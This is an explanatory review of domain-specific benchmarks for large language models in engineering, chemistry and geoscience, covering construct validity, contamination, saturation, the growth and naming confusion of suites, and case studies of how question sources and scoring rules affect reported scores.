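# Domain-specific benchmarks for large language models in engineering and science: their growth and their validity

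## What is a domain-specific benchmark, and what would make its score valid?

A benchmark for large language models is a set of test items, or a program that generates them, and a rule for scoring the answers. Developers and researchers use benchmarks to compare these models, which are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The best-known benchmarks cover broad abilities such as mathematics or general knowledge. A domain-specific benchmark covers a single specialised field, such as control engineering or geoscience. A benchmark is also called a suite, and a suite for one field is called a discipline suite.

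People who build a discipline suite usually want to assess domain competence, the ability to do the work of the field. Social scientists call such an ability a construct. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) contrasts constructs with a person's height, which can be measured directly. A test score is only indirect evidence about a construct, and may be strong or weak evidence. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, defines construct validity as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about what the benchmark targets.

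### The parts of a suite

Suppose mechanical engineers write a benchmark of 200 multiple-choice questions about centrifugal pumps, each with four options. In one question, a pump delivers 40 cubic metres of water per hour at 1,450 revolutions per minute, and the candidate must work out how much it will deliver at 1,740 if the standard scaling laws for pumps hold. The options are 33.3, 48, 57.6 and 69.1. Flow rises in proportion to speed, so the answer is 40 × 1,740 ÷ 1,450 = 48. The wrong options correspond to likely mistakes. A candidate who squares the speed ratio, which is correct for pressure head, gets 57.6, and one who cubes it, which is correct for power, gets 69.1.

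Each question with its options is an item, and the answer key holds the reference answers. The scoring rule defines how to compare a response with the key and how to combine the results. Here, a response gets one point if it matches the key and zero otherwise, and the score is the average over all 200 items. A model that answers 150 items correctly scores 75%.

That figure means little without a reference point. One is the chance level, the score expected from random guessing, which is 25% with four options. If the model knows the answers to a fraction k of the items and guesses evenly on the rest, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/4, so a score of 75% corresponds to k = 2/3. Another is a human baseline, the score that people reach on the same items. Suppose a dozen practising pump engineers average 80% without reference books. They might reach 95% with their handbooks open, and second-year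 students might reach 55%, so a comparison with "humans" is hard to interpret unless the benchmark paper reports who took the test and under what conditions.

### What the item formats require of a model

The same knowledge of pumps can go into several kinds of item. Five are common in technical fields.

| Format | Example | What the model has to do | Marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Pick the new flow from four numbers | Recognise the right option or rule out the others | Match with the key |
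| Short answer | State the new flow | Produce the value and its unit | Match with the key, within a tolerance such as 2% |
| Free response | Explain why a pump rattles and loses pressure when the water is hot | Find a cause and argue for it | An expert, or an LLM judge (a language model that marks other models' answers), applies a marking guide |
| Document-based question | Find in a data sheet the inlet pressure that the pump needs at a given flow | Locate the right curve or table and read it | Match with the key, or a marking guide |
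| Executable design task | Choose a pump and pipe sizes for a small water network | Produce a design that meets the requirements | Simulation-based grading: engineering software runs the design and checks it |

Multiple-choice items are easy to mark, but, as Bean and colleagues note, models can game them and they rarely resemble real use, while free text is more realistic but harder to evaluate. An executable design task doesn't need a single correct answer, since many designs may satisfy the requirements. But the simulator checks only the requirements that somebody wrote down, so a network with a valve that no maintenance crew can reach may still pass. A model may also fail the task for reasons unrelated to hydraulics. It may write the input file in the wrong syntax, or the harness, the program that gives the model its prompts and tools and records what it does, may mishandle the file.

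### From a score to a claim

A suite of 200 pump questions is meant to show something about a model beyond its answers to those questions, and this takes several steps of inference. *Validation of educational assessments* (Cook and Hatala, 2016), a primer for educators in the health professions, explains a scheme by the measurement theorist Michael Kane that separates scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision. For the pump suite, the argument goes from the model's answers to its performance on similar questions, then to its knowledge of the field, and finally to its competence at the work.

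All of this depends on accurate scoring. If the answer key contains a wrong answer, or the marking program rejects "48.0 m³/h" because the key contains "48", the score is inaccurate and the error carries into every later step.

Inferring a model's performance on other items of this kind from these answers is mostly a matter of statistics. *Reflections on a framework for validation* (2015), published by the exam board Cambridge Assessment, describes the target of the inference as the range of tasks that the assessment might reasonably have covered under its syllabus. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, use the model's average error on the test items to estimate its expected error on new items from the same source. They write the average error as R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where f(xᵢ) is the model's response to item i, yᵢ is the reference answer and ℓ measures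 the discrepancy between them. They consider the estimate sound if the items are independent of the model, are independent samples from one distribution, and are numerous enough.

For the pump suite, 200 independent items give a standard error of about three percentage points, so the model's rate on further items could plausibly lie anywhere from 69% to 81%, a range that includes the engineers' 80%. More items would narrow the range, but they wouldn't make up for failing the other conditions. If the 200 items are 20 templates with the numbers changed, and the model gets all versions of a template right or all of them wrong, the suite provides about as much information as 20 items would.

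The next step, inferring knowledge of the field from performance on items of this kind, fails when the items cover only part of what practitioners know. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that candidates sit without a calculator. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so success on it wouldn't predict performance with larger numbers. Similarly, a thousand items about clean water wouldn't show whether a model knows anything about pumping slurry.

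Competence at engineering work requires more than knowledge of the field. An engineer selecting a pump often starts from an incomplete specification, has to find out what is missing, and may notice that the client's stated flow cannot be right. A self-contained question removes these steps. Errors also all count equally in an average score, although in practice one error may slightly reduce the pump's efficiency and another may destroy the pump.

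A decision to use the model also depends on how serious its errors would be and how likely a reviewer is to catch them. The same evidence can be enough for one use but not for another. *Preliminary validity evidence for a platform-specific assessment tool for robotic setup*, a July 2026 study of a checklist for setting up a surgical robot, concluded that its evidence supported feedback to trainees but did not yet justify accreditation.

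Reynolds (2026) argues in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that gathering evidence for each step and adding it up isn't enough, because two well-supported steps may concern different things. Suppose the pump suite tests a model alone, and a firm then runs a successful trial of the same model with the firm's selection software and an engineer who checks the results. The trial may justify using that arrangement, but the benchmark score adds nothing to the argument unless somebody shows that the score predicts the trial's outcome. Reynolds gives a case from law, where vendors advertised research tools as free of hallucination (invented content) based on how they had built them, and a later evaluation found hallucination on more than 17% of queries.

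It is often easier to defend the claim that one model is better than another than the claim that a model is right three times out of four, and a suite may support the first without supporting the second. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs whose test set researchers re-created in 2019. Models did 11% to 14% worse on the new photographs, but their ranking stayed the same.

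### The kinds of validity

The vocabulary for these problems comes from psychology. Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association, led by the psychometrician Lee Cronbach, decided what researchers should investigate before publishing a test. Kindel (2022), in *Much Ado about Test Standards in Postwar US Psychology*, traces the modern notion of construct validity to the committee's 1954 report. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, wrote the classic statement of the idea and presented it alongside the types of validity that testers already used.

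Content validity is the degree to which a benchmark's items represent the whole of the work or knowledge being tested. Cronbach and Meehl's procedure was to define a universe of items and sample from it systematically. For a benchmark on logging drill cores, geologists could list the rock types, fractures and damaged sections that core loggers meet, and write items in proportion to how often each occurs. A benchmark built from whatever old exam papers were available would have a much weaker claim to content validity.

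Criterion validity is the agreement between a score and some measure of performance outside the test. Cronbach and Meehl call it concurrent when the tester obtains both measures at about the same time, and predictive when the outside measure comes later. In their example, an employer has no interest in whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but the score on a block test may predict something that matters to the employer. Similarly, a process-safety benchmark would have criterion validity if its scores agreed with the grades that senior engineers, unaware of those scores, gave to the same models' hazard reviews of actual plants.

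However, the criterion may be no better than the test, since senior engineers disagree with each other too. Cronbach and Meehl draw an analogy to the thermometer, which people first trusted because it roughly agreed with their sense of touch. It then proved more consistent than touch, for example by giving nearly the same melting point for different samples of a material, and people stopped treating touch as the standard.

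Construct validity matters most when neither an outside criterion nor a list of content is fully adequate, which seems to be usual for something as broad as domain competence. The investigator then looks for a pattern of results that the proposed explanation of the scores predicts and rival explanations do not. For example, if a benchmark measures the ability to interpret seismic sections (images of rock layers made from reflected sound waves), scores should fall sharply when the testers withhold the images. If the scores hardly change, something other than interpreting the images accounts for them.

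Correlations between tests provide further evidence of this sort. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, required that independent measures of the same trait agree (convergent validity) and that a test correlate less strongly with measures of other traits (discriminant validity). Their classic example of a test that failed was a 1930s test of "social intelligence". Three of its parts correlated at only .23 to .31 with one another (1 would be perfect agreement), and at .31 to .48 with the corresponding parts of a test of general mental alertness. The data provided no evidence that social intelligence was a separate ability.

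Suppose one structural engineering benchmark uses multiple-choice questions and another uses software to check beam designs. They would show convergent validity if they ranked twenty language models in much the same order. If the multiple-choice benchmark agreed equally well with a test of general reading comprehension, it would lack discriminant validity, and its agreement with the beam benchmark would no longer be good evidence that either measures structural engineering. Campbell and Fiske also warned that every test combines the trait it measures with a method of measuring it, so two tests may agree because they share a format. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) found that a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings better than a shared subject did in one set of language model benchmarks.

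Later theorists regarded all of these as evidence for construct validity. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, argued that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score and not to the test. Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, quotes a similar definition from the joint standards of the American professional bodies for testing. On this view, "a valid benchmark" is at best shorthand, since the pump suite might be good evidence of textbook knowledge but poor evidence of design ability.

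### Contamination, shortcuts and saturation

Messick also described two ways a test can be too easy for the wrong reasons, and both have close counterparts in language models. In one, a clue in the item may lead a candidate to the answer. For models, such a clue is usually called a shortcut, because it makes the item answerable without the intended knowledge. The pump question above contains one by accident, since the correct option is the only whole number.

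Messick's other case is material that some candidates already know, such as a sight-reading test that uses a piece the musician has practised. The counterpart for language models is contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in the training data. Contamination violates the condition that the items be independent of the model, so a high score may reflect memory of those items.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so near the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits on which current methods reach about 99.87%. As a working test for saturation, Desai and colleagues set aside any benchmark on which the normalised gap between the best and median models' scores was below 0.05. A saturated benchmark can still reveal a weak model, but saturation doesn't show that the leading models have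 mastered the field, because the benchmark may have covered only the easier part.

### Why a general science exam may not be enough

An engineer or geologist could look up a model's score on a well-known general exam instead of using a discipline suite. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) criticises claims of general reasoning ability that rest on such scores, including scores on graduate-level exam questions. Stanford HAI's policy brief on the same work, *Validating Claims About AI*, argues that correct solutions to International Mathematical Olympiad problems do not by themselves establish expert-level mathematical reasoning, which also requires adaptability and common sense. General exams may also fail to cover what a specialist needs. A physics exam may contain a question on fluid flow, but probably none on which edition of a design code applies, or on what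 to do when a data sheet omits the test temperature. A geologist may need to know whether a model can work from a noisy borehole log that uses local names for the rock formations. A high exam score is useful evidence that a model knows the underlying physics or chemistry, but a model can know all of it and still apply a superseded code.

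## Why are there so many suites, and how carefully are they built?

The first large science benchmarks for language models covered several subjects. Sun, Han and colleagues (2023) assembled about 18,000 questions in chemistry, physics and biology for *SciEval*, although their comparison table lists 15,901. Their main source was Socratic, a website where the public asks and answers study questions. Its answers were open-ended and hard to mark, so the team had GPT-4 shorten each one and write three wrong alternatives. They added items from existing medical and chemistry datasets, and open questions on twelve university laboratory experiments. They also wrote programs that generate new items from physics formulas and molecular data, to guard against memorisation. GPT-4 averaged 74% on the fixed questions but only 26% on the generated physics items, on which most models scored near chance.

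Coverage is uneven across subjects. Chemistry accounts for 10,035 of the fixed questions and physics for 1,657. Only 36 of the physics questions test the application of knowledge rather than recall or calculation.

A year later, *SciKnowEval* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reached 70,203 problems in biology, chemistry, physics and materials science. It sorts them into five levels, from memory to application. The memory level holds 56% of the problems and the application level 6%, so most of the extra problems test recall.

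Other groups built benchmarks for single disciplines, and then for parts of disciplines. In chemistry, *ChemLLM* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents a test of 4,100 multiple-choice questions on molecules and reactions. *QCBench* (2025) covers only quantitative chemistry. *ChemPro* (Baranwal and Vyas, 2026) divides its questions into four sections of increasing difficulty. For *ChemInsight*, Hu, Zou and colleagues (2026) wrote 203 multi-step problems, mainly in organic chemistry.

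Some engineering benchmarks cover a single field, such as ElecBench for electric power, DrafterBench for civil engineering, FDM-Bench for one kind of 3D printing and *PetroBench* (2026) for petroleum engineering. Among the broader ones, *EngiBench* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has 1,760 problems from three groups of engineering subfields, and the *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (2026) has over 57,000 items in nine fields. For geography, *GeoBenchLLM* (Ferreira Rodrigues, Radouane and colleagues, 2026) combines 421,041 examples about places, distances and routes.

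The table below lists twelve suites. The figures for SciBench, SciAssess, LAB-Bench and the larger ChemBench come from a comparison by Feng and colleagues. *Domain Specific Benchmarks for Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models* (Anjum, Arshad and colleagues, 2025) describes DesignQA.

| Suite | Year | Field | Items | Source of items | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciEval | 2023 | Chemistry, physics, biology | About 18,000 | Q&A website, existing datasets, formulas | Mostly multiple choice |
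| SciBench | 2023 | Physics, chemistry, mathematics | 789 | Textbooks | Free response |
| SciKnowEval | 2024 | Biology, chemistry, physics, materials | 70,203 | Papers, textbooks, databases, older benchmarks | 75% multiple choice |
| SciAssess | 2024 | Chemistry, biology, drugs, materials | 1,579 | Papers, databases | Mixed |
| LAB-Bench | 2024 | Biology | About 2,400 | Papers, databases | Multiple choice |
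| ChemBench (larger) | 2024 | Chemistry | 7,059 | Exams, books, databases | Multiple choice, free response |
| ChemBench (from ChemLLM) | 2024 | Chemistry | 4,100 | The same nine tasks as the model's training data | Multiple choice |
| DesignQA | 2024 | Mechanical design | 1,449 | Rules and drawings from a student racing competition | Questions on text and images |
| EngiBench | 2025 | Control, structural, chemical and related engineering | 1,760 | Older benchmarks, university material, competitions | Set answers, plus 43 open-ended tasks |
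| ERI | 2026 | Nine engineering fields | Over 57,000 | A taxonomy of fields, question types and difficulty levels | Seven question types |
| GeoBenchLLM | 2026 | Geography | 421,041 | Twelve public datasets | Mixed |
| ChemInsight | 2026 | Mainly organic chemistry | 203 | Chemists' own questions | Free response |

It is hard to say how many such suites exist because the surveys count different things. *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (Ni, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers 283 "representative" benchmarks of all kinds, with separate chapters on natural science and engineering. *LLMs4All* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has a benchmark section for each of fifteen groups of academic disciplines, from history to electrical engineering. The engineering table in Anjum and colleagues' survey has about twenty entries, but one is a system for writing factory-control code and another is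 a review of 947 studies. The trend is clearer than the total, since Bean and colleagues, whose review is discussed below, found more qualifying benchmark papers each year.

### What drives the growth

The papers usually justify a new suite by citing a gap in the literature. *Toward Engineering AGI* (2025) stated that no existing benchmark captured the demands of engineering design. In September 2025, Zhou and colleagues described their work as among the first systematic evaluations on real engineering problems. Six months later, the ERI paper stated that the profession still lacked a comprehensive benchmark across several fields.

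All these statements can be true because each concerns a different combination of features, but the combinations are sometimes narrow. Ferreira Rodrigues and colleagues compared GeoBenchLLM with four earlier geographic benchmarks. One matched GeoBenchLLM on cognitive levels, worldwide scope and answer formats, and they criticized the earlier benchmark mainly for having only 900 questions.

The benchmark's total includes training and development data, and the test portion is 191,807 items. About 91% of those come from two sources of synthetic puzzles, one about the relative positions of objects and the other about finding a path across a grid. Only 87 test items require the coordinates of a real place. The paper reports each dataset separately, so the puzzles don't dominate the results, but the total is a poor measure of how much geography the benchmark covers.

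Saturation is another reason to write new tests. Bean and colleagues observe that standard benchmarks now saturate quickly. A harder, specialised benchmark can separate the leading models again, but it doesn't always do so. On ERI, frontier models were already near expert level in all nine fields when the paper appeared, and only much smaller models clearly failed.

General tests may also rank models in the wrong order for a specialist's purposes. *SciCustom* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ranked ten models on expert-written questions in technical chemistry and compared the result with rankings from general tests. The rank correlation was 0.03 with GPQA, a graduate-level science exam, and 0.31 with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects. In organic chemistry, however, the correlation with GPQA was 0.72. With only ten models, a rank correlation has to be about 0.65 before chance is unlikely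 to explain it, so most of these figures are weak evidence. MedQA, a medical exam, also had a correlation of 0.72 with the technical chemistry ranking, which is hard to attribute to shared content.

Teams that train a model for one field need a way to show that it works. Zhang and colleagues released their chemistry model with seven million training examples and their own test, ChemBench. They reasonably objected that many earlier tests scored an answer by how closely its wording matched the reference, so a wrong answer in the right style could do well. Their model beat GPT-4 on six of ChemBench's nine tasks, but its training data consisted of those same nine tasks, and GPT-4 had no comparable training. The result shows that the training worked on those tasks, but it is much weaker evidence that the model was better than GPT-4 at chemistry in general. Geoscience has a similar pair in the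 model K2 and its test GeoBench.

Language models have also made questions very easy to write. For much of SciKnowEval, Feng and colleagues gave a model passages from papers and textbooks and asked it to produce questions and answers. A model then checked whether each answer could be found in its passage, and two experts inspected about 5% of the questions. Finally, a model summarised the faults the experts found, then removed items with similar faults from the whole set. This procedure can catch an answer with no basis in the text, but it is less suited to catching a question that makes no sense without the passage, or a passage that is itself wrong, unless an example falls within the 5%.

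Gu and colleagues also automated the choice of subject. Their system starts from 641 scientific topics, each about as broad as a textbook chapter, and a small model labels a large store of existing questions and answers by topic. When a user describes a need, several language models vote on which topics matter. The system sorts the matching questions by relevance and uses a binary search to find the point where most of the models stop judging them relevant. It then draws a smaller sample and has a model write wrong options. In chemistry, the resulting rankings correlated with those from expert-written tests at 0.42 to 0.89, depending on the subfield. They also produced a test for pericyclic reactions, a class of organic reactions that had no benchmark of its own. If this approach holds up, anyone will be able to generate a suite on request, and the number of suites will no longer mean much.

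The chance to publish probably also encourages new suites, although the evidence is circumstantial. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has a track for datasets and benchmarks, and *Toward Engineering AGI* appeared there. Journals in specific disciplines also publish benchmarks. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) cites one on engineering simulations from *Communications Engineering*, and *PetroBench* cites ElecBench from *Engineering Applications of Artificial Intelligence*. A research group can therefore publish a new suite as a result in itself, but may earn less credit for checking someone else's.

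### Different tests with the same name

A reader who finds a score on "GeoBench" has to work out which test it refers to. K2's GeoBench tests language models on geoscience. *GEO-Bench* (2023) has six tasks in classifying satellite and aerial images and six in marking out regions within them. Its successor is *GEO-Bench-2* (2025). GeoBenchLLM tests geography, as does an earlier set of 39,378 questions called GeoBenchmark. The names have confused specialists too, since Ni and colleagues include the image benchmark GEO-Bench in their survey of tests for language models.

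At least three engineering projects use the name EngiBench. In August 2025, Felten, Apaza and colleagues released *EngiBench*, a software library for comparing optimisation and machine-learning methods on simulated designs, such as beams and aerofoils. A method proposes a shape and a physics simulator computes how well it performs, so no language model is needed. In September, Zhou and colleagues released another EngiBench, a benchmark of written engineering problems. In November, *A Comprehensive Benchmark and Hierarchical Reasoning Prompting for Large Language Models* (2025) introduced a third EngiBench, a set of expert-annotated questions, along with a method for prompting models to reason in stages.

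Chemistry has two tests called ChemBench, both in the table above, and papers sometimes give the name to a third. Hu and colleagues use it for an eight-task suite from 2023 that other papers call ChemLLMBench. They also report a ChemBench score for Claude 3.5, a model that did not exist in 2023, so the figure must come from a different suite or a later run. Mistakes like this are easy to make, and they can lead readers to compare scores from different tests.

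### What a review of 445 benchmarks found

The most thorough evidence on how researchers build benchmarks comes from a review that Bean and colleagues published in November 2025. They began with 46,114 papers from three machine learning conferences (ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS, 2018 to 2024) and three language processing conferences (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, 2020 to 2024). A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini then screened them for relevance, leaving 522. In a trial on 50 papers beforehand, the model had agreed fairly well with human labels, with an F1 score of 84% (F1 accounts for both missed papers and false alarms). Finally, 29 expert reviewers read the 522 papers and kept 445.

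For each paper, a reviewer answered a fixed list of questions about what the benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring and the paper's claims. A second reviewer independently coded 46 of the papers. Their agreement, measured by kappa, averaged .524, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On a yes/no question, that would correspond to agreeing about 76% of the time. Small differences between the figures below are therefore not worth interpreting.

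| What the reviewers recorded | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines what it measures | 78.2% |
| Includes handcrafted items | 43.3% |
| Reuses items from other benchmarks | 42.6% |
| Uses items from human exams or other existing sources | 38.2% |
| Includes data generated by language models | 31.2% |
| Uses convenience sampling (whatever data is at hand) for part of its items | 27.0% |
| Uses random sampling for at least part of its items | 17.1% |
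| Scores by exact match, at least in part | 81.3% |
| Uses an LLM judge, at least in part | 17.1% |
| Reports uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Compares models with people | 32.4% |
| Offers evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

The categories overlap, since only a third of the benchmarks drew on a single source. The paper is unclear about how many benchmarks used convenience sampling. It reports that 12.3% relied on this method exclusively and "another" 27.0% in part, but later treats 27.0% as the total.

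The reviewers judged 47.8% of the definitions to be contested, and a definition is of limited use if others in the field would reject it. The figure for validity evidence should also be read with care, because it includes papers that only argued that their tasks were realistic. Bean and colleagues report that 31.2% of papers compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting. In the detailed coding, however, 119 entries record that the benchmark was itself realistic, and only 23, about 5% of all entries, record a comparison with results from a realistic setting. Even papers at leading conferences rarely gave evidence of criterion validity.

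The paper makes eight recommendations, each with a checklist. Benchmark builders should define what they are measuring and what they leave out. They should keep other abilities from affecting the score, for instance by testing separately whether a model can produce the required output format. The items should be a representative sample of the possible tasks. Builders who reuse a dataset should say so and compare results on the old and new versions. All builders should prepare for contamination by testing for it and holding some items back. The last three recommendations are to use statistical methods when comparing models, to analyse the models' errors, and to justify the claim that the benchmark measures what it is supposed to. The paper allows builders to skip points on the checklists if they explain why.

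ChemInsight shows why the advice on statistics matters. The benchmark is careful in several respects. Chemists wrote original questions, other experts checked them, and the team sampled eight answers per question from each model. Besides accuracy, the benchmark has a "depth score" for 23 bundles of linked questions. A bundle scores 2S·sin³(πω/2), where S is the number of points earned and ω is the share of the bundle completed. A model that completes half a bundle gets only about 18% of the maximum, so the formula strongly rewards finishing. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost the same accuracy, 21.5% and 21.2%, but depth scores of 6.9% and 5.9%. Hu and colleagues call this a meaningful distinction and suggest that GPT-5 engages more deeply with complex problems. They give no margin of error, and with 23 bundles a difference of one percentage point could easily come from a few questions.

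Bean and colleagues acknowledge that their review may miss benchmarks from industry and specialised venues. SciBench appeared at one of the six conferences they covered, but SciEval appeared at AAAI, which is not among the six, and ElecBench in an engineering journal. The review also excludes everything from 2025 and 2026. Even within the sample, the reviewers classed 321 entries as tests of general capabilities and only 118 as tests of specific applications, a group that includes medicine and law as well as engineering. The percentages therefore describe the habits of machine-learning researchers up to 2024 and don't show how discipline suites compare. Those suites might do better, since their authors know the subject, or worse, since fewer of those authors specialise in evaluating models.

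### Would fewer suites be better?

Specialists can write tests that a general team would not think of. DesignQA uses the rulebook of Formula SAE, a student racing competition, and drawings from the MIT team to test whether models can tell if a design complies with the rules. FDM-Bench tests whether models can find faults in the instructions that drive a 3D printer. Without specialists, some fields would have almost no benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues point out that general benchmarks contain little engineering and that most of it is factual recall. *FM4SAR-Bench 1.0* (2026) covers the interpretation of radar images, a skill that a general exam is unlikely to test.

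A specialised suite can also locate a weakness precisely. Hu and colleagues added 50 simple diagnostic questions to ChemInsight. Reasoning models predicted the properties of compounds with about 90% accuracy. But all ten models scored only 29% to 57% at converting a compound's common name into SMILES, a notation that writes a molecular structure as a line of text. A chemistry team could address this weakness by giving the model a conversion tool.

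ChemInsight's main score may largely measure skill with SMILES notation, since differences in handling SMILES accounted for about 82% of the variance in overall results. That skill matters less if the model has access to ordinary chemistry software, which does SMILES conversions almost perfectly.

Having many suites also leaves less effort for checking and updating each one. Hu and colleagues' paper dates from November 2026, but the newest models in it came out about a year earlier, so its top model score of 27.8%, against 36.3% for human experts, reflects models from late 2025. With a few well-maintained suites, researchers could test new models as they appear and give each item more expert review.

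More suites do not always provide more independent evidence, because some draw on the same sources. SciEval includes 1,000 questions from PubMedQA, which is based on biomedical abstracts. SciKnowEval draws on SciEval, PubMedQA and MMLU, and MMLU is also a source for Zhou and colleagues' EngiBench. Feng and colleagues, who built SciKnowEval, had language models reword the borrowed questions and reorder the options. This makes exact memorisation less useful, but the questions still test the same knowledge. If a model does well on all of these suites, the results may agree partly because some of the questions are the same.

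## Where do the questions come from, and what does the source do to the score?

Geoscience is useful for comparing question sources because researchers have built tests of it from exams, research papers, textbooks and, in some of the newest suites, the data files scientists work with. Language models wrote the questions for several of these tests.

### Exam questions

*K2* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presented a language model for geoscience and a test for it, GeoBench. K2 started as LLaMA-7B, a general model with seven billion parameters. The team trained it further on 5.5 billion tokens (word fragments) of geoscience text, mostly from papers, and then on examples of instructions and answers.

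The test includes five years of geology and geography questions from China's national entrance exam for postgraduate study, which a professional translator put into English. There are 183 of these in multiple-choice form (the paper also gives the count as 182) and 939 open ones. The test also includes 1,395 multiple-choice questions on geology, geography and environmental science from the Advanced Placement (AP) exams that American high-school students take.

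Exam questions come with an answer key and a known level of difficulty, which saves a lot of work. But Deng and colleagues kept just the text-only questions from the Chinese exam, which excluded any with a map or a cross-section. The open questions, which are probably closest to what a geologist writes, also carried little weight. Ten practitioners graded answers to 50 of these questions on a scale from 1 to 3, and K2 averaged 2.13 for correctness against 2.04 for the original LLaMA.

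For the multiple-choice questions, Deng and colleagues read each model's answer from its token scores instead of having it write one out. A language model gives every possible next token a score, so they ended each prompt with "The answer is" and compared only the scores of the option letters. The softmax function turns these scores, z_A, z_B, z_C and z_D, into probabilities, for example p(A) = exp(z_A) / [exp(z_A) + exp(z_B) + exp(z_C) + exp(z_D)]. The letter with the highest probability counts as the answer.

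This method takes little compute and always produces an answer, but it doesn't let the model reason before answering. It also compares only the probabilities of the answer letters, so a model that puts 2% on "B", 1% on each other letter and 95% on the word "the" is scored as answering B. A model that always favors one letter will score the share of questions whose correct answer is that letter.

A year later, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024) ran the same test in *GeoGalactica* on a larger, 30-billion-parameter geoscience model. They built it from Galactica, a general science model, and also published scores for ChatGPT and random guessing. The table below combines results from the two papers.

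| Model | Postgraduate exam (%) | AP exams (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 27.1 | 20.0 |
| LLaMA-7B | 21.6 | 27.6 |
| Vicuna-7B | 26.4 | 16.8 |
| Alpaca-7B | 31.1 | 29.1 |
| K2-7B | 39.9 | 29.3 |
| Galactica-30B | 41.2 | 38.5 |
| Galactica-30B with Alpaca training | 42.6 | 44.1 |
| GeoGalactica-30B | 46.6 | 36.9 |
| ChatGPT | 48.8 | 20.0 |

On the postgraduate questions, K2 beat the next best model of its size by 8.8 percentage points, a gap of at most 16 questions that chance alone could produce. The number of questions is also uncertain. With 183 questions, 39 right answers would be 21.3% and 40 would be 21.9%, so LLaMA's score of 21.6% must come from a set of a different size. All the postgraduate scores in the K2 paper's main comparison would fit a set of 148 questions.

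On the AP questions, K2 did no better than other small models. Deng and colleagues suggest that high-school geoscience is largely human geography and environmental science, which an earlier science model had already been trained on. The extra training appears to have worked on the postgraduate questions but to have done almost nothing on the AP questions, so a reader who saw only one of the scores would misjudge its effect.

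ChatGPT's result is stranger because it got almost half of the postgraduate questions right but scored exactly at the stated chance level on the high-school AP questions. A lack of knowledge probably doesn't explain this, and the AP questions were clearly answerable, since a Galactica model got 44.1% of them right.

A fault in the scoring seems more plausible. Lin and colleagues do not explain how they scored ChatGPT. If it wrote out its answers and a program misread the letters, or if it kept choosing the same letter, its score could easily be near 20%. Vicuna's 16.8% also suggests a scoring fault, because it is about three standard errors below 20%, and random guessing on 1,395 questions would rarely score so low. A copying error is also possible, since ChatGPT's score matches the random-guessing score to the decimal. Another possibility is a different set of questions, since no whole number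 of correct answers out of 148 or 183 gives 48.8%.

Lin and colleagues suggest that training on research papers may leave a model weak on basic knowledge. This explanation fits GeoGalactica, which beat the original Galactica on the postgraduate questions and fell slightly behind it on the AP ones, but it does not fit ChatGPT, a general model. The two papers do not settle the question, and the 20% is poor evidence of what ChatGPT knew.

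### Questions written from research papers

Exams cover what teachers expect students to know. To get closer to research, *EarthSE* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) starts from about 100,000 Earth science papers. Its broad set, Earth-Iron, has 4,133 questions. A harder set, Earth-Silver, draws on about 10,000 papers from high-impact journals, and a set of dialogues, Earth-Gold, draws on the roughly 1,000 most cited of those.

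For the two question sets, a small language model read each abstract and picked one of eleven task types, such as calculation or experimental design. GPT-4 then read the paper and wrote a question, an answer and a step-by-step explanation. Its instructions were to choose one specific detail and to avoid phrases such as "according to the paper", and a second pass removed any that remained. Programs then checked for formatting faults, and language models checked for wrong answers and questions with more than one correct option.

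Finally, the team tested the questions on a range of models, dropped questions with an accuracy above 80%, and asked experts which of those between 60% and 80% to keep. Xu and colleagues also mention human verification in general terms, but they describe no other expert decision about the question sets, so models did most of the checking of a model's work.

The results seem inconsistent with that last step. The eleven models in the paper averaged 89.5% on Earth-Iron's multiple-choice questions, and ten of them scored above 90%. If the team had removed everything above 80%, the average should be much lower. Perhaps they screened with weaker models or applied the threshold differently.

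The comparison between Earth-Iron and Earth-Silver provides the cleanest evidence in this field of how the source affects scores. The team used the same procedure for both sets but different papers, and average multiple-choice accuracy was 89.5% on Earth-Iron and 54.4% on Earth-Silver. Question format had an even larger effect, with accuracy within Earth-Iron falling from 89.5% on multiple-choice questions to 14.5% on fill-in-the-blank ones.

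Xu and colleagues attribute the low scores to gaps in the models' knowledge of Earth science, but some of the difficulty may come from the items. On Earth-Silver's true/false questions, Claude 3.7 scored 41.2% and Gemini 1.5 scored 44.8%, both below the 50% expected from guessing. One possible cause is the screening, which removes easy items. Good models tend to be marked wrong on questions with wrong answer keys, so these questions are not removed.

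In the first turn of each Earth-Gold dialogue, the model summarises existing methods in a research area and their limitations. In the second, it proposes a new method and criticises it. The reference answers come from a published paper. The model gives three responses, and GPT-4 ranks them together with the reference. If the reference ranks in place i, the retention rate is r = (i − 1)/3, which is 0 when the reference ranks first. Gemini 2.5 reached 50.6%, and no other model passed 38%.

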